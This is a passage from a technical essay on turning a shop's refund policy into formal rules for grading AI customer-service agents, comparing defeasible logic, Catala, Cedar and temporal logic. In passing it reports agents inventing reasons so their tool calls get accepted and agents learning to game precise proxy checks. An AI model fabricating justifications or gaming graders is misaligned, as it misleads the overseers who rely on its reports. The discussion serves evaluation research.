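Suppose the shop adds a rule: "Refunds on accounts flagged for fraud always need approval." The find_customer tool also returns the flag. Amount, recall and flag together give eight cases. The last two columns show whether the refund needs approval, first if the shop ranks the fraud rule above the recall exception, then if it ranks the recall exception higher.

| Above 200 dollars | Recall | Flag | R4 | Fraud rule | Fraud rule higher | Recall exception higher |
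|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | – | – | no | no |
| no | no | yes | – | approval | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | – | – | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | – | approval | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | approval | – | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | approval | approval | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no approval | – | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes | **no approval** | **approval** | yes | no |

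The rules conflict only in the last row, and only if "unless" gives agents permission to refund recalled items without approval, which would contradict the fraud rule. If "unless" only limits where R4 applies, R4 doesn't apply to recalled items and there is no conflict. The word "always" suggests that the shop wants approval, but a manager could reasonably argue that the shop owes a refund on a recalled product regardless of the flag.

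Ranking the recall exception higher has an odd result that few people would notice without writing out the cases. A flagged customer would need approval to get a refund on a recalled 60-dollar kettle but not on a recalled 240-dollar coffee machine, because R4 and its exception cover only refunds above 200 dollars.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "policy loophole" for a point where the policy text is missing a rule or contradicts itself, so that a competent agent could justify more than one action. Benchmarks that accept only one action count the other defensible ones as errors. A checker should therefore report the last row as unsettled until the shop ranks its two rules.

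### Folding every exception into the rule

With the fraud rule on top, one formula covers both rules:

$$flag \vee (large \wedge \neg recall) \to approved$$

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) describes a mechanical way to let one rule override another. The encoder adds the negation of the stronger rule's condition to the weaker rule. For example, the permission to refund recalled items without approval gains the condition "and the account isn't flagged". This always works, but every new rule means editing older ones, and after a few rounds of edits no formula corresponds to any one sentence of the procedure.

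Naming the exception is tidier. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translates a large part of a 1981 statute into rules like those of the programming language Prolog. Section 11(1) of the act makes certain people British citizens, "subject to" a subsection that excludes some of them. The program's rule for 11(1) ends with the condition that the person is not "prevented by 11.2", and a separate rule defines who is prevented. At the returns desk, a refund would need approval if it is above 200 dollars and not *excused*. Adding a new excuse would then require a new rule for *excused*, but no change to R4.

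Sergot and colleagues wanted the program to resemble the act because that makes it easier to trust and update, but they couldn't always manage it. Section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, which changes who counts as the father under the act. They therefore had to replace "x is a parent of y" with "x is a parent of y on date z" in every rule that used it.

### Ranking the rules

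Another approach ranks the rules without changing them. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing companies' AI systems, compares matching rules first by priority, then by effect (Deny beats Approve, which beats Allow), then by how specific they are, and finally by version.

Comparing rules by effect can cancel an exception. Suppose the encoder gives equal priority to "Approve refunds above 200 dollars", which presumably means that a person has to approve them, and "Allow refunds on recalled items". A 240-dollar refund on a recalled machine matches both rules, but Approve takes precedence over Allow, so the exception is ignored. Making the exception more specific doesn't help, because the comparison by effect comes first. The encoder has to rank the recall exception above the approval rule (R4) and the fraud rule above both.

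Defeasible logic puts such rankings inside the logic itself. A conclusion stands unless a stronger rule defeats it. *Representation results for defeasible logic* defines a theory as a set of facts, a set of rules, and a *superiority relation* that states which rule wins when two rules have opposite conclusions. Strict rules ($\to$) hold without exception, defeasible rules ($\Rightarrow$) can lose to other rules, and defeaters ($\rightsquigarrow$) can block a conclusion but never establish one. The returns desk needs four defeasible rules:

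| Rule | Source in the prose |
|---|---|
| $r_0:\ refund \Rightarrow \neg needs$ | Implied: most refunds need no approval |
| $r_1:\ large \Rightarrow needs$ | R4 |
| $r_2:\ large, recall \Rightarrow \neg needs$ | R4's exception |
| $r_3:\ flag \Rightarrow needs$ | Fraud rule |

The superiority relation is $r_1 > r_0$, $r_2 > r_1$, $r_3 > r_0$ and $r_3 > r_2$. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012) explains that versions of defeasible logic differ in how they draw conclusions. In a common version, a conclusion holds if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is weaker than some applicable rule for it. For a large refund on a recalled item and a flagged account, $r_2$ is a rule against requiring approval, but $r_3$ is stronger, so the refund needs approval.

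If the encoder leaves out $r_3 > r_2$, neither rule overrides the other, and no conclusion follows in either direction. This is the correct result when the procedure doesn't settle the case.

The encoder could instead write the recall as a defeater, which would block R4 without establishing that the refund needs no approval. But a defeater blocks a conclusion whichever rule supports it, so it would also block the fraud rule unless that rule ranks above it.

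### Catala

*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) reports that researchers who encode statutes found that general-purpose logic programming doesn't always suit legal reasoning, and that some of them built languages with defeasibility as a core feature. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed one of these, Catala, for laws that amount to calculations, such as those on tax and family benefits.

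Statutes usually state the general case first and modify it later. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts up to 250,000 dollars of profit on the sale of a home, and a later paragraph raises the cap to 500,000 dollars for some married couples. Catala similarly lets a base definition have exceptions written elsewhere in the text. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If none applies, it uses the base definition. If exactly one applies, it uses that exception instead. If two or more apply, it stops with a conflict error.

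R4 and the fraud rule look like this, leaving out the declarations:

```
label r4 definition needs_approval equals amount >$ $200

label recall exception r4 definition needs_approval
  under condition recalled consequence equals false

exception recall definition needs_approval
  under condition flagged consequence equals true
```

Each exception names the definition it overrides, so the fraud rule is an exception to the recall exception. Merigoux and colleagues found exceptions to exceptions in real statutes, though rarely. The fraud rule also applies when there is no recall, because an exception can apply even if the condition of the definition it overrides is false.

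If the encoder had attached the fraud rule directly to r4, alongside the recall exception, two definitions would apply to a recalled item on a flagged account with no ranking between them, and the program would stop. Merigoux and colleagues regard this error as a sign of either a programming mistake or a fatal flaw in the law. The program stops only when an input triggers the conflict, so *CUTECat* (2024) applies concolic execution to Catala programs, which generates test inputs by working out which conditions lead to each path through a program. With eight cases, an encoder can try them all.

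Merigoux and colleagues recommend that a programmer and a lawyer transcribe a statute together, putting the code for each paragraph of law directly after it. While encoding French family benefits this way, they found a bug in the official implementation.

### Cedar

Cedar (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) is a language for writing rules about who may do what in a software system. Amazon Web Services uses it in its products, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* uses a language model to translate agents' written policies into it. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. A request succeeds if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does, so a forbid always overrides a permit, and the order of the policies doesn't matter.

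```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource);

// R4
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 20000 }
unless { context.approved || context.recalled };

// Fraud rule
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.flagged }
unless { context.approved };
```

The rules no longer conflict, even without a ranking, because a recall switches off only the first forbid policy. If the shop wanted recalls to override both policies, the encoder would have to add the recall exception to the second one too. A separate policy permitting refunds on recalled items would have no effect, because either forbid policy would override it.

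Missing data can disable a rule in Cedar, because Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). If the record has no *flagged* field, the fraud rule causes an error and the refund goes through. If the encoder declares the field optional, Cedar's validator can catch this in advance by requiring the policy to check that the field exists before reading it. The encoder still has to decide that a missing flag means "ask for approval".

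Cedar also makes it safer to fold an exception into a rule. A program can translate two sets of policies into logical conditions, and an SMT solver can then search for a request on which they differ. In Cutler and colleagues' example, a to-do app has one policy that lets every user create lists and view their own, and another that forbids interns to create lists. If someone merges the two by excluding interns from the first policy, the solver finds an intern who can no longer view his own lists. An evaluator could run the same comparison after every change to a procedure to find a refund whose verdict changed. In Cutler and colleagues' tests, such queries took 75 milliseconds on average.

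### Which encoding is closest to the prose

For these two rules, the Cedar version is closest to the prose. Each sentence becomes one policy, and "unless" appears where the prose has it. The only change is that "needs approval" becomes a ban on unapproved refunds. In Catala, the encoder has to state a ranking that the prose leaves out, which is useful for finding gaps.

Catala handles a later sentence that changes a value better than Cedar does. If the shop wrote "in December, the limit is 300 dollars", a Catala encoder could define the limit separately and add an exception to it, as with the tax cap, while a Cedar encoder would have to edit the policy for R4. The single folded formula resembles the written procedure least. None of these notations helps with an exception as vague as "in exceptional circumstances" until someone decides what it covers.

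Cedar evaluates one request and Catala computes one result. Neither takes a trajectory as input, so another program must first work out from the log whether there was a recall, an approval or a flag. Rules about order, such as R1 and R5, still need a formula or a state machine.

### An exception that nobody checked

Suppose the maker recalled the coffee machine, but the agent refunds 240 dollars without approval and without calling check_recall. R4 depends on whether the maker recalled the item, not on whether the agent checked, so the refund complies with R4. The formula at the start of this section flags the refund as a violation because the log contains no recall.

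Sergot and colleagues' program for the British Nationality Act interprets "not" as failure to prove, so if it can't prove that an exception applies, it treats the exception as not applying. This relies on the *closed-world assumption* that anything not known is false. Sergot and colleagues consider the assumption natural for exceptions, but it fails for the act's rule on abandoned newborns, who are citizens "unless the contrary is shown". The contrary would be that neither parent qualifies. If the program concluded this from its failure to find a qualifying parent, a baby with unknown parents would lose the citizenship that the act was meant to give.

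The fraud rule has the same problem. If the agent never saw the flag, a closed-world checker treats the account as unflagged and passes the refund. Assuming an unseen fact is false is cautious when the fact would relax a rule, as a recall does, but risky when it would trigger one, as a fraud flag does.

A grader should therefore query the recall database as it stood at the time, and record separately whether the facts allowed the refund and whether the agent had established those facts. The unchecked refund passes the first test but fails the second. SOPBench's action graph likewise fails agents that reach the right outcome without the required checks. If the shop wants every agent to check, R4 should read "unless check_recall shows a recall".

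### What to do after a violation

Suppose the shop also has a repair rule: "An agent that has paid a refund without the approval it needed must hand the conversation to a colleague." Philosophers call this a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, because it applies only once someone has failed in another duty. Standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation, handles such rules badly. It writes $O\,p$ for "it ought to be that $p$", meaning that $p$ is true in every ideal world, and it doesn't allow $O\,p$ and $O\,\neg p$ to be true together. Roderick Chisholm published the classic counterexample in 1963:

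1. Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours: $O\,go$.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: $O(go \to tell)$.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: $\neg go \to O\,\neg tell$.
4. He doesn't go: $\neg go$.

Sentences 1 and 2 imply $O\,tell$, while 3 and 4 imply $O\,\neg tell$, so the logic derives a contradiction from four sentences that are plainly consistent. Rewriting sentence 3 as $O(\neg go \to \neg tell)$ removes the contradiction, but sentence 3 then follows from sentence 1 alone, because Jones goes in every ideal world and $\neg go$ is never true there. Rewriting sentence 2 as $go \to O\,tell$ makes sentence 2 follow from sentence 4. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes both failures and lists several families of solutions, including temporal ones. The underlying problem is that nobody breaks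 a rule in an ideal world, so ideal worlds don't show what to do after a rule is broken.

Governatori argued that temporal logic might not suit compliance checking, even though it seems a natural fit for logs in which a violation comes first and the repair later. In his invented privacy act, nobody may collect personal information without a court order, but destroying illegally collected information before accessing it is a defence. Medical information is off limits to anyone who isn't permitted to collect personal information. He calls a run *weakly compliant* if it contains a violation that it later compensates for.

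The obvious formula for the defence is $(\mathsf{G}\,\neg A \wedge A) \to \mathsf{G}\,B$, where $A$ is collecting the information and $B$ is destroying it. Its condition can never hold, because $A$ can't happen now and also never happen. Governatori's more careful version writes "permitted" as "eventually happens", but it accepts a run that collects both kinds of information without an order and then destroys the personal information, even though nothing excused collecting the medical information.

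Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault, since a permitted act may never happen. They sort the runs into three groups with ordinary temporal formulas. For the repair rule, let *breach* be a refund without the approval it needed:

| Verdict | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg breach$ |
| Weakly compliant | $\mathsf{F}\,breach \wedge \mathsf{G}(breach \to \mathsf{F}\,transfer)$ |
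| Violation | $\mathsf{F}(breach \wedge \neg\mathsf{F}\,transfer)$ |

Every run satisfies exactly one of these. The reply is convincing for grading, because a checker only has to sort runs. But Alechina and colleagues did part of the legal reasoning by hand. Their formulas replace "permitted to collect personal information" with "has a court order", so if the act gained another ground for permission, someone would have to rewrite them. Folding exceptions has the same drawback.

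Governatori counts a compensated violation as legal but less than ideal. At the returns desk, a repaired breach should still fail R4 because the money has already gone out, but it should score better than an unrepaired one. If R4 and the repair rule are separate constraints with equal weight, a repaired breach earns half the points for the pair and an unrepaired one earns none. As with R5, the compliance rate for the repair rule should cover only the runs where the rule applied.

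### A supervisor's one-off override

Suppose request_approval also returns a comment, and a supervisor writes: "Approved. Her card was stolen, so use a bank transfer this time." If the agent does so, the checker reports a violation of R3, which allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) cites research that found unplanned exceptions "surprisingly frequent" even in modern business processes, so such cases will probably come up in grading.

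The British Nationality Act program had a similar problem with vague phrases such as "good character". Its encoders could have it give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character", or ask the user or an expert for missing facts. A checker can do both by reporting "R3 broken, unless the comment at step 4 waives it" and sending the case to a reviewer. The reviewer has to confirm who wrote the comment, which rule it waives and which refund it covers.

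Once the reviewer has recorded the waiver, the encoding can treat it as another exception, one that applies only to that refund. In Catala, the waiver goes at the top of the exception tree. In Cedar, the encoder must add it to the `unless` clause of every `forbid` policy it can waive, so the shop has to decide whether a supervisor's comment can waive the fraud rule. If supervisors had a tool for waiving a named rule for a named order, the review would be unnecessary.

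### How well models handle exceptions

No study since 2025 appears to isolate errors on exceptions in agents' tool calls. The nearest evidence comes from *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a conversation and a policy and asked them to list the rules that the conversation violated. When the policies contained only independent rules, GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 58.1%. When the policies also contained exceptions and conditional rules, these rates fell to 35.3% and 30.4%. These policies were also longer, with about 29 rules instead of 16, which may explain part of the drop.

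Exception rules became the largest source of error for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception when its condition wasn't met, because one phrase in the conversation resembled that condition.

When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant parts of the policy, GPT-5.5 got 51.5% of the cases with exceptions exactly right, slightly more than its 47.8% on independent rules. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a smaller model built for policy checks, improved from 2.0% to 42.3% on the cases with exceptions. The main difficulty is therefore probably finding which rules interact, so evaluators who use a language model as a judge should give it each rule together with its exceptions. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the correct answers, though human experts agreed with over 90% of a sample.

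*ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests how well models adapt to context, found low error rates in handling exceptions. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, the model kept to the default rule although a documented professional exception applied, and in 1.3% it invoked an exception whose conditions weren't met. *AGENTIF* (2025), which tests instruction-following in agent settings, distinguishes misjudging whether a rule's condition holds from ignoring the rule even though the condition holds.

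Models also have trouble following priority rankings. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested models on conflicting instructions with declared priorities, and no model followed the correct order in at least 95% of its usable replies, even with only two priority levels. An agent at the returns desk may therefore skip the approval on a flagged account even if its instructions state that the fraud rule comes first.

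## Rules that resist formal encoding

None of the encodings so far has a formula for R6, which tells the agent to slow down and offer a human colleague if the customer seems distressed. Rules resist encoding for different reasons, and the reason affects an evaluator's options. These are to measure something that stands in for the rule, have a language model judge that one rule, rewrite the rule, log more, or leave the rule out and report the omission.

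### Vague words

The easiest way to encode R6 is with a keyword list. Suppose the checker treats a customer as distressed if she writes "upset", "crying", "awful" or "desperate", and then checks whether the agent offered to involve a colleague. In each row below, the agent processes the return as usual and makes no such offer.

| Customer's message | Distressed? | Keyword checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
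| "I'm desperate, this is the third time I've written." | yes | violation | correct |
| "The baby monitor makes a crying noise when it's off." | no | violation | false alarm |
| "I'm not upset, I'd just like to send it back." | no | violation | false alarm |
| "My husband bought it the week before he died. I can't look at it." | yes | pass | missed violation |

Adding "died" to the list would catch the last message, but it would also flag everyone whose battery died.

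A longer list wouldn't solve the problem, for a reason the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*. He distinguished vagueness from *open texture*. A vague word, such as "heap", has no sharp boundary in ordinary use, but a more exact definition can give it one. Open texture is the possibility of a case that no one foresaw when defining the word, such as a creature that looks like a cat but grows to a gigantic size. "Distressed" has both problems. A shop could fix the vagueness by listing signs of distress, but the list could miss a customer who is in tears while an AI assistant writes polite messages for her.

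The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in the park clearly covers a car, but it's doubtful whether it covers a toy car or roller skates. Even R3 has open texture, because it allows refunds to a gift card "already on the account", and it's unclear whether that includes a card the customer added five minutes into the conversation. R6 is harder to encode than R3 because its doubtful cases come up all the time.

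A language model can read the message about the husband correctly. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, split a policy into narrow questions for a small model and combine the answers with ordinary code. For R6, the small model could check each customer message for distress, then check whether a later agent message offers a colleague. Their system starts with the whole policy as a single question. Stronger models then split or reword questions where the program fails, and generate new cases that the program probably judges differently from the policy. On four tasks, including one on escalation in 371 dialogues, Mazza and Levi report that their system had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared and that its verdicts hardly changed between runs.

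However, humans label only a small starting set of cases, and a strong model labels the rest, so for R6 the program would mostly learn how the strong model labels distress. The small model also isn't given the policy, so each question has to contain its own definitions, and a person or a model still has to write down what counts as distress.

A judge that handles one rule at a time can also be badly wrong about a rule that people find clear. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a simulated flight-booking service with 20 rules and used a model judge for four of them, including explicit confirmation before a change. Two of the paper's authors annotated 208 cases and agreed on 207, but the judge matched them on only 39.6% of those 207. It reported 159 violations where they found 42. Because the annotators were authors, their agreement may overstate how clear the rules are,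 but that can't explain a gap this large. An evaluator who uses a judge for R6 should first compare it with a supervisor's verdicts.

### The quality of an explanation

Suppose the shop adds the rule "If you decline a refund, explain clearly why." A program can check that the agent sent a message after the decision, and it can measure sentence length. But "Your item is ineligible" would pass both checks without explaining why the item is ineligible.

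A better substitute is a comprehension test, in which a model that sees only the agent's explanation answers the question "Why did the shop decline the refund?" and the checker compares the answer with the actual reason. This catches explanations that are empty or wrong. It will miss many that are hard to follow, because a language model can interpret jargon that would confuse a customer.

The shop could also write the explanations itself and require the agent to send them word for word. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of which requirements a program can enforce on agents, lists such response templates among the methods that take little effort. The τ²-bench retail policy, as reprinted in *τ-Voice* (2026), requires that after calling the transfer tool, the agent send the message "YOU ARE BEING TRANSFERRED TO A HUMAN AGENT. PLEASE HOLD ON." A program can check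 this perfectly, but it's a terrible message to send to the customer whose husband died.

### Reasons for acting

A procedure might include the rule "Transfer a customer only because the request is out of scope." If a customer asks for a competitor's price to be matched, which none of the agent's tools can do, one agent might transfer her because the request is out of scope and another because the conversation has become long. Their logs could be identical, in which case no formula over the log can distinguish them.

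Logging more is of limited help. Elkoussy and Perez model an agent that produces a thought before each tool call, but their record of the call omits the thought. An evaluator could add it, and the returns desk's transfer tool already takes a *reason* argument. But the agent writes both the thought and the reason, and agents sometimes invent a reason to get a call accepted, as they did with urgent trips in *MENTOR*'s travel-booking task.

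The published retail policy avoids the problem by requiring a transfer "if and only if" the agent can't handle the request within the scope of its actions. This condition depends on the request, not on the agent's reason for transferring. An agent that transfers an out-of-scope request because the conversation was long therefore passes. This matters little, because an agent with that habit will also transfer requests it could have handled, which breaks the rule. To catch those violations, the evaluator has to include some long conversations with in-scope requests.

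Effort is harder to rewrite this way. In the telecom policy that Barres and colleagues published, the agent must also "try your best to resolve the issue" before a transfer. The policy has a workflow for technical support, so a grader could require the agent to complete the relevant steps first. But this would penalise an agent that correctly recognises at step two that it cannot resolve the issue.

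### Events outside the log

Suppose the shop has the rule "Refund only after the warehouse has received the parcel." The rule is precise, but none of the seven tools reports on parcels, so the trajectory doesn't show whether the agent followed it. The evaluator can check the refunds against the warehouse's scans, or the shop can give the agent a tool for looking them up.

This obstacle is usually the easiest to remove, and removing it is mostly engineering work. The same approach works for some rules about dialogue. If the customer had to press a button to approve each refund, the log would contain R2's "explicit yes" as an event, and no model would have to interpret her message. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* recommends hardcoded confirmation of this kind. The drawback is that customers who write "go ahead, please" would still have to press the button.

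### Purposes

The rule "Avoid needless inconvenience to the customer" sets a goal and leaves the means to the agent. Asking for a name and postcode is needless if the customer has given a working email address, but necessary if the email lookup failed. To judge whether the request was needless, a grader has to compare what the agent did with what it could have done.

A grader could approximate the rule by counting repeated requests for information the customer has already given, exempting any questions that other rules require. Counting every question or measuring the length of the conversation would penalise agents for following R2, which requires them to ask before every change. Repeated requests are only one common kind of inconvenience, so the report should list this measure under its own name, such as "repeated questions", and not as compliance with the original rule.

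The bank policy in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents that have to search a body of documents, contains both a vague and a numeric rule for transferring customers to a person. The agent should transfer a customer "only if you absolutely have to". If the agent can handle the issue but the customer keeps asking for a person, the agent may transfer them after the fourth request. The number makes the rule much easier to check, although a program still has to recognise a request for a person. But an agent can comply fully and still give a miserable experience to a customer who asks three times and gives up.

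### Rules about several runs together

Suppose the shop adds the rule "Treat like customers alike", and the agent refunds Ana's late return but refuses Ben's, although their cases are the same in every relevant way. The rules set no deadline for returns, so each decision is allowed on its own.

No encoding that judges one trajectory at a time can catch this. The encoding must permit a run with a refund, because the shop could refund everyone in this position, and a run with a refusal, because the shop could refuse everyone. Ana's run and Ben's run therefore both pass, even though the rule forbids that combination.

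Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements *hyperproperties* in a paper first presented in 2008. HyperLTL, a later extension of temporal logic, can express them because its formulas quantify over whole runs:

$$\forall \pi\, \forall \pi'.\ \ like(\pi, \pi') \to (\mathsf{F}\,refund_\pi \leftrightarrow \mathsf{F}\,refund_{\pi'})$$

A rule might require that, for any two runs with similar customers, either both contain a refund or neither does. AgentLTL can't express this rule because its quantifiers stay within a single run.

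The formula needs a definition of *like*, which is as vague as "distressed". It also counts chance differences as discrimination. If an agent grants late refunds at random to 30% of customers, two like customers get different results with probability $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, even though the agent favours nobody. An evaluator who cares about favouritism should compare refund rates instead. The simulated customer can send the same request 100 times under each of two names. At a refund rate of 30%, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Ben might still object that a lottery isn't equal treatment, and the shop would have to decide whether he's right.

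Some rules that span several runs are easier to encode. To check "One goodwill credit per customer per year", a grader only needs the number of earlier credits, which it can look up in the database as it stood before the run.

### Ten rules from the retail policy

The rules below come from the τ-bench and τ²-bench retail policies. "Fully" assumes that the log includes messages and groups events by turn.

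| Rule | Encodable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the customer by email, or by name and zip code, even if she gives a user ID | fully | The log contains the lookup and its result |
| Cancel or modify only pending orders; return or exchange only delivered ones | fully | The database contains each order's status |
| Refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card | fully | The database contains both |
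| Make one tool call at a time, and never in the same turn as a message | fully | A program can count the events in a turn |
| After a transfer call, send the fixed message | fully | A program can compare the text |
| Get an explicit yes before changing the database | partly | The order of events is clear, but someone has to interpret the reply |
| Help only one customer per conversation | partly | A program can detect calls on another customer's account, but not advice given about it in a message |
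| Don't make up information | partly | A program can match names and numbers with tool results, but not an invented procedure |
| Transfer if and only if the request is out of scope | partly | The log contains the transfer, but someone has to decide what the customer wanted and whether the agent could do it |
| Give no subjective recommendations or comments | not | "Subjective" is too vague to tell a forbidden comment from ordinary politeness |

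All five of the fully encodable rules concern tool calls, database records or fixed text. The other five depend on what somebody meant.

### What published encodings cover

Published encodings of these policies are mostly limited to rules that are easier to encode. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) encodes τ²-bench's 1,242-word airline policy as constraints for an SMT solver. It includes the rules on tool use but leaves out behavioural rules that aren't tied to a particular tool.

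| Encoding | Policies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Winston and colleagues | airline | Rules on tool use |
| He and colleagues (Soteria) | airline, retail | Rules on state-changing calls that a program can enforce from the tool calls |
| *LEANGUARD* | retail, airline, telecom | The "tool-enforceable subset", in 45 rules |
| Mishra and colleagues | τ-bench | Ten rules drawn from the policy document |

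Winston and colleagues had a language model estimate the coverage of an earlier draft of their encoding. The estimate was about 95%, but many of the draft's rules were too weak. One allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but didn't forbid later ones, so the solver accepted later cancellations too. A coverage estimate can count a rule as present even if its formula forbids nothing. Winston and colleagues then corrected the encoding by hand.

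Kang and colleagues classify Winston and colleagues' system as one that uses only a call's arguments. That seems wrong, since the system uses a language model to extract the values of its variables from the conversation as well. The encoding can therefore include a condition such as "the customer confirmed", but its verdict depends on the model extracting that value correctly.

He and colleagues checked each policy clause by clause to make sure every rule of the kind they cover had at least one specification. This is more careful than an estimate, but it has the same weakness, as the authentication gap in their retail specifications showed. *LEANGUARD* (2026) writes its rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Two of these rules are deliberately stricter than the policy, and the paper counts the calls they block separately. Anyone who encodes a substitute for a rule should also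 count the calls it blocks separately.

Mishra and colleagues have a verifier for each of their 20 airline rules, but they designed the rules and verifiers together. Some verifiers check only a proxy for the rule. For example, one rule tells the agent to recommend higher-margin fares "when appropriate", and its verifier compares the fare the agent quoted with the fares available. The judge performed badly, so they replaced it with fixed programs for its four rules, and they acknowledge that these programs may miss violations that depend on meaning. On τ-bench, eight of their ten verifiers are deterministic and two are heuristic.

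*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* gives the broadest count of requirements that programs could enforce. It found 42 of 51 in τ²-bench and 17 of 18 in CAR-bench, which tests in-car assistants, but only 34 of 57 in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on medical records. The study excluded out-of-scope requirements before counting. A coverage figure means little without a list of what the encoders left out. An agent can ignore every grieving customer and still score 100%, so an evaluator at the returns desk should publish "R1 to R5 scored, R6 not scored" next to any compliance rate.

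### Is a rule that can't be encoded a bad rule?

Many people who write specifications would say yes. If nobody can say what "distressed" means, the agent can't know what the shop wants, and two supervisors may grade the same conversation differently. Trying to encode a rule also often exposes a fault in it, as it did with R1's gap for unopened orders and R2's lack of any provision for batches.

The opposing view is that some rules are vague on purpose. Hart argued that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and, partly for that reason, don't know exactly what they want in cases they haven't imagined. If they fix everything in advance, they decide those cases blindly. This is why the law sets speed limits but also requires drivers to take reasonable care. R6 requires the agent to notice something that the shop can't list, and any list would replace the shop's aim with a narrower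 one.

Agents can also learn to game precise substitutes. Mishra and colleagues trained a model to play customers who provoke violations, and rewarded it partly on their judge's verdicts. With one training method, the judge reported 302 missing confirmations, up from 133, but a deterministic check verified none of them. An agent trained on a keyword version of R6 could similarly learn to offer a colleague whenever the word "upset" appears, and only then.

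Whether a rule is suitable for grading should depend on whether competent people agree about cases, even if they can't state the rule behind their verdicts. If the shop's supervisors read fifty conversations and nearly always pick out the same distressed customers, R6 is a good rule, though it needs a reader to apply it. If they disagree on half of the conversations, it's a bad rule for grading, even if it's useful as advice. The retail policy's ban on subjective comments would probably fail this test.

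The shop can also split R6. "If the customer asks for a person, offer one" is nearly encodable and covers the least excusable failures. The rest of R6 can keep its vague wording, and a supervisor or a tested judge can score it.

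## Who writes the encoding, and what people get wrong

Splitting R6 into a part for a program and a part for a human reader changes what the shop requires of its agents, so whoever does it needs the authority to set policy. Smaller choices, such as whether one yes covers two refunds, also change the policy. The number of these choices an encoder faces depends largely on whether the prose or the encoding was written first.

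### Formal-first and prose-first encodings

In formal-first work, the author starts from a program or a set of formulas and writes prose to match. Elkoussy and Perez generate each task from a template, a difficulty level and a random seed, which together determine the prompt, the reference run and the constraints. They write constraints directly over the tools' signatures and say that this avoids translating from natural language. For SOPBench, Li and colleagues also produced both the code and the prompt text for each condition.

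In prose-first work, someone formalizes a text that already exists, as Sergot and colleagues did with the British Nationality Act. Such texts rely on what their readers already know. *SOP-Bench* reprints part of a real patient-registration procedure from the University of North Texas Health Science Center, in which steps 4 and 6 both require staff to verify the patient's insurance, without explaining how or why they should do it twice. The clinic's staff presumably know whether one check satisfies both steps, but an encoder has to decide.

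Experts drafted the benchmark's own procedures, and a language model then revised them to fit a data schema, subject to the experts' approval. For example, "Calculate smoking risk using preferred methodology" became "Calculate smoking risk (Never, Former, Current)". The revision settled part of what the original left open, so people encoding the new version won't have to ask what "preferred methodology" meant.

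Formal-first benchmarks can't measure translation loss, the difference between the runs the prose permits ($P$) and the runs the encoding permits ($E$). Measuring it requires evidence about $P$ that doesn't come from $E$, such as the judgement of people who follow the procedure, but these benchmarks use $E$ to define the right answers. If the prose describes the code badly, the benchmark counts the mismatch as the agent's mistake.

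SOPBench's first paper shows how the prompt and the code could differ. One of its examples lets users book a driving test if they are "at least 16 years old", while another describes the age condition as "above 16". If the code accepts a 16-year-old but the prompt says "above 16", an agent that follows the prompt will refuse the booking and fail the test case. These are illustrations in the paper, and the actual prompts may be consistent.

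A formal-first benchmark can still be useful for testing translators. An evaluator could hide the code, ask somebody else to formalize the prose, and compare the result with the hidden code. But the prose is probably easier to formalize than a real procedure, because it contains only rules that could already be expressed in code, which would have excluded the returns desk's R6.

The τ-bench policies allow prose-first work, since several groups have encoded them without having written them. But no shop or airline operates under them, so encoders have no manager to ask what an unclear sentence was meant to achieve.

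### Who can settle an unclear rule

| Author | What they know | What they may miss | Can they settle an unclear rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy owner, such as the manager who set the 200-dollar limit | What each rule is for | What the log records and what a formula permits | Yes |
| Domain expert, such as an experienced returns clerk | How real cases go and which steps matter | Knowledge so familiar that they forget to state it | Only if the owner agrees |
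| Engineer | The tools, their results and the notation | That a sentence has a second reading | No |
| Benchmark author | The rules and the code, having written both | How messy real procedures are | Yes, but only for the benchmark |
| Language model | The notation, and how shops usually work | How this shop works | No |

In practice, the engineer decides what many unclear rules mean by writing the formula. Yu and colleagues noticed that the confirmation rule has two readings and reported a violation rate for each. An engineer who saw only one reading would have reported one rate, and the shop would have had no reason to question it.

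Elkoussy and Perez recommend that domain experts write and review the constraints in sensitive settings. Reviewing is more realistic than writing, but a returns clerk who can't read formulas will need to judge specific cases instead. For R3, the engineer could ask her whether a refund may go to a gift card that the customer added five minutes into the conversation. The engineer should then record the question, the answer and who gave it, so that anyone who disputes a verdict knows whom to ask.

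### Mistakes in temporal logic

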